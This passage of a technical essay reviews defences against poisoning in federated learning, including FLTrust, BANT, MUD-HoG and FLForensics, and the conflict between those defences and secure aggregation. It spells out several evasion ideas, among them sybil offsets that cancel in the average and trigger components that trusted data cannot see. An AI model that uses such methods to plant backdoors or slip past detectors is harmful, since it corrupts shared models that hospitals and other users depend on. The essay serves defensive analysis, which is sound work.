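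The sign rule can also harm honest minorities. Suppose two of ten clients push a parameter upward because of a class only they hold, and the other eight push it up or down at random. With a threshold of 4, the server reverses the update 85% of the time, which on average moves the model away from what the two clients' data support. In the experiment with two malicious clients, adding the sign rule to the two tests lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's targeted class from 63.8% to 57.7%.

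All the clothing and CIFAR-10 results above come from evenly divided data. When Tabassum and Wu divided the clothing images unevenly and made six clients malicious, the backdoor's success rate rose to 20% and accuracy fell to 79%.

The paper is also inconsistent about how the two tests combine. In the text, the server removes a client only if both tests flag it, but in the algorithm, it removes a client if either test does. The algorithm's rule is harder for an attacker to evade, because the attacker has to pass both tests instead of just one, but it also excludes more honest clients. If each test independently flagged 10% of honest clients, the text's rule would exclude 1% of them and the algorithm's would exclude 19%.

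An attacker could evade even the stricter version. Fung and colleagues consider two sybils that send a + z and a − z, where a is the poison and z is noise that cancels in the sum. An attacker could choose such offsets once and reuse them every round. With five sybils and offsets twice as long as a, the vectors can be at right angles to one another while their average is still a. Each sybil then sends the same vector every round, but no two sybils send similar vectors. FoolsGold can ignore parameters that matter little to the model, which defeated the noise when the attacker put it in those parameters, but the attacker can put the offsets in important parameters too. Limiting the vectors' length would help, because these are 2.2 times as long as the poison alone.

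### Honest clients with poor data

Most detectors sort clients into honest and malicious. Gupta, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need*, add a third category for honest clients with blurred or noisy data. They point out that such a client may hold classes that no other client has, so the server should reduce its weight instead of removing it.

The detection method MUD-HoG tracks an average of each client's gradients over the last few rounds and a sum over all rounds. It looks for reversed gradients and added noise in the average, and for flipped labels in the sum, where small changes toward a shared aim accumulate. With up to 47.5% of clients malicious, the model lost only about 1% of its accuracy.

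MUD-HoG separates attackers who add noise from honest clients with poor data by looking for a gap in their distances from the other clients, on the assumption that attackers lie further out. An attacker who adds less noise could be grouped with the honest clients with poor data and keep a reduced weight. Gupta and colleagues leave backdoors out of their study and assume that attackers poison every round, whereas STAR-FL's consistency test works best when attackers poison only some rounds.

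*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often classify honest clients as malicious, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. In the paper's defence, SafeFL, the server generates a dataset during training and tests clients on it. But a dataset built only from past global models derives from the clients' own messages. In the ten-client example, it would be the same whether the tenth client was honest or poisoned, so the server couldn't use it to tell which.

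### A small trusted dataset

A server can obtain independent information by collecting some data itself. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server gather about 100 clean examples and train on them in each round, as a client would. Let g₀ be the resulting update. The server gives client i the trust score

max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

so an update that points against g₀ gets no weight. It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages the updates, weighted by their scores.

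The ten-client problem was unsolvable because the server received the same ten numbers whether the tenth client was honest or poisoned. The trusted data supply an eleventh number that can differ between the two cases. If the tenth client is honest and the trusted examples represent all ten clients, the gradient on those examples is x − 1. If the tenth client is poisoned, the trusted examples represent the other nine, and the gradient is x. At x = 0.5, the gradient is therefore −0.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. FLTrust correctly moves the model up to 1 in the first case and down to 0 in the second.

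The trusted set must be large enough for the server to detect the difference. If nine tenths of the examples pull the model toward 0 and one tenth toward 10, these values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. An average of 100 examples then has a typical error of 0.3, which is small enough to distinguish 1 from 0. With nine examples, the typical error is 1, as large as the difference itself.

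Neither case requires an honest majority. On handwritten digits, FLTrust withstood several existing attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious. Against an attack designed for FLTrust with full knowledge of the system, it stayed accurate with 40% to 60% of clients malicious, depending on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious, that attack left FLTrust with an error of 20%, compared with 69% for the trimmed mean and 82% for the median. The clients also improved accuracy, as a digit classifier trained only on the trusted examples had an error of 21%, while FLTrust without an attack had 5%.

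The proof holds for any number of attackers, but it assumes that the clients and the trusted set all draw from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover honest clients with unusual data. Its error bound grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to trusted examples. With 11 million parameters and 100 trusted examples, one factor in the bound is already above 600, so the numerical guarantee is of little use.

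Cao and colleagues tested unrepresentative trusted sets by drawing more and more of the 100 examples from a single class. The table gives the model's error, and the columns marked "attack" give it under the strong attack designed for FLTrust.

| Share from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 18% | 20% |
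| 40% | 6% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate imbalance in the trusted data did little harm without an attack. But when one class made up 80% of the trusted examples, each of the other nine classes had only about two, and on CIFAR-10 the model did no better than chance even though every client was honest.

### Testing updates on a trusted loss

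Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, use trusted data to test what each update does to the model. In their method, BANT, the server computes how much client i's gradient alone would lower the loss F on the trusted examples:

dᵢ = max(0, F(x) − F(x − ηgᵢ))

It then smooths each client's share of the total improvement over time:

wᵢ ← βwᵢ + (1−β) dᵢ/Σⱼdⱼ

The server uses these weights to average the updates, but ignores any gradient that would raise the trusted loss in the current round. In the ten-client example, suppose the trusted loss is ½x², with x = 5 and η = 0.1. Each of the nine clients' gradients would lower the loss by 2.4, while the tenth client's would raise it by 2.6, so the server ignores the tenth.

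Smoothing averages each client's scores over time, rather than its gradients. It protects an honest client that draws an unlucky batch, but Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that it also lets attackers keep their weight. With β = 0.9, a client that earns trust and then barely reduces the trusted loss still has 35% of its old weight ten rounds later. It can use that weight for harm the trusted examples don't reveal, as long as each update slightly lowers the loss on those examples. A second version, AutoBANT, drops the smoothing and searches in each round for the weights that reduce the trusted loss most.

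BANT needs only one honest client. Its guarantee, which covers convex losses, leaves a squared gradient of up to

3ζ²_max + 4e(N)

besides terms that shrink with longer training and smaller steps. Here e(N) is the error from having only N trusted examples, and it falls roughly as 1/N. Unlike the floor for client momentum, cδζ², this one doesn't shrink when there are fewer attackers. The server is in effect training toward its trusted data, which may differ from the clients' data even if everyone is honest.

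The most realistic experiment used electrocardiograms from five hospitals, with 10,000 to 20,000 records each. The server had 100 trusted records from a separate public dataset. The table shows F1 scores for detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm.

| Rule | No attack | Flipped labels, 3 of 5 hospitals | Inner-product manipulation, 4 of 5 | Baruch and colleagues' attack, 2 of 5 |
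|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, plain averaging | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Centered clipping with bucketing | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| FLTrust | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| BANT | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

BANT still worked when four of the five hospitals were malicious, which no rule based only on the clients' updates could guarantee. Molodtsov and colleagues say FLTrust failed because it needs an honest majority, but it doesn't need one, and in the last column it failed with only two malicious hospitals. Byz-VR-MARINA scored only 0.12 without any attack, which also weakens the comparison. The experiments included no backdoors.

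### What the trusted data leave out

If the trusted examples in the ten-client problem all resemble the nine clients' data, their gradient is x whether the tenth client is honest or poisoned, so they don't help the server tell the two cases apart. FLTrust and BANT would then both lead the model to 0, which is wrong if the tenth client is honest.

A random set of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population, and the server would need about 300 patients for a 95% chance of including at least one. Deliberately collecting cases from the group would work better, but the server has to know that the group exists and label its members correctly. In the opening example, the server could find out which hospital's labels are right from a few images of the uncommon mutation whose genetic tests had been independently repeated, but not from another thousand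 images of common mutations.

Backdoors exploit the same gap. Suppose a malicious update consists of an honest part of length 1 and a trigger part of length t, which is at right angles to g₀ because no trusted image contains the trigger. FLTrust's rescaling and trust score together reduce the trigger part to t/(1+t²) of an honest client's whole contribution. This is at most half, but an attacker can repeat it every round. Under BANT, if the trigger part doesn't affect the loss on clean images, the update gets as much weight as an honest one and the trigger part keeps its full size.

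FLTrust did better than this in its own tests, where backdoors worked at most 3% of the time. But those attackers multiplied their updates by the number of clients, and FLTrust's rescaling cancelled the increase. The tests are therefore weaker evidence that FLTrust would stop a patient attacker who sends updates of normal length.

Once a backdoor has been used, someone may notice the misclassified image, which gives the server another source of outside information. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients* proposes FLForensics, which starts from such an image and identifies the clients that trained the model to misclassify it. It identified malicious clients with an accuracy at or near 100% in all of the paper's experiments, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged no honest clients. A version that used only the misclassified image wrongly flagged at least eight, presumably because honest clients with many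 images of the attacker's chosen class also push the model toward that class. The method can't prevent the first misuse, and the server has to store past models and updates in case it needs to trace an attack.

### When the server can't see individual updates

All these detectors need access to each client's updates. Many federated systems prevent that because an update can reveal something about the data behind it. Under secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Every message looks random, but the random numbers cancel when the server adds the messages.

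Fung and colleagues state that FoolsGold requires secure aggregation to be off. FLDetector, STAR-FL, FLTrust and BANT, as their designers describe them, also require this, as does taking a median or running Krum over client momentum. Clients can still compute their momentum privately, but the server needs access to each client's vector to apply either rule.

One compromise is to add up clients' updates in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group totals, much like bucketing. The groups have to be very small. If ten of 100 clients are malicious and the clients are split into random groups of ten, about two thirds of the groups contain an attacker, so a median over groups can fail. With groups of two, attackers can spoil at most ten of the 50 totals, but each client's update is hidden only by being added to one other. A server could also test each group's total on trusted data, though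 rejecting a total would discard the honest members' updates too.

The conflict gets worse if the server keeps records over time. Suppose it reshuffles the groups each round and knows who is in them. If the clients' updates hardly change, each round gives the server ten equations for the same 100 unknown updates, and after about a dozen rounds it can probably solve for all of them. Noisy updates would require more rounds. The server would then know which clients persistently push in an unusual direction, but it would also have recovered the lasting part of every honest client's update, which secure aggregation is meant to hide.

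Cryptography can avoid some of this trade-off. A client can prove that its update's norm is within a set limit without revealing the update. This stops oversized updates but not a small push repeated every round. Two servers can also each hold a random-looking share of every update and compute a median or a trust score together. Neither sees any client's update as long as they don't collude, but this takes more computation than a simple sum.

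Special hardware in the client's device could ensure that it runs the agreed program. But as Fung and colleagues point out, poisoned data would still pass this check, as it would the zero-knowledge proofs mentioned earlier.
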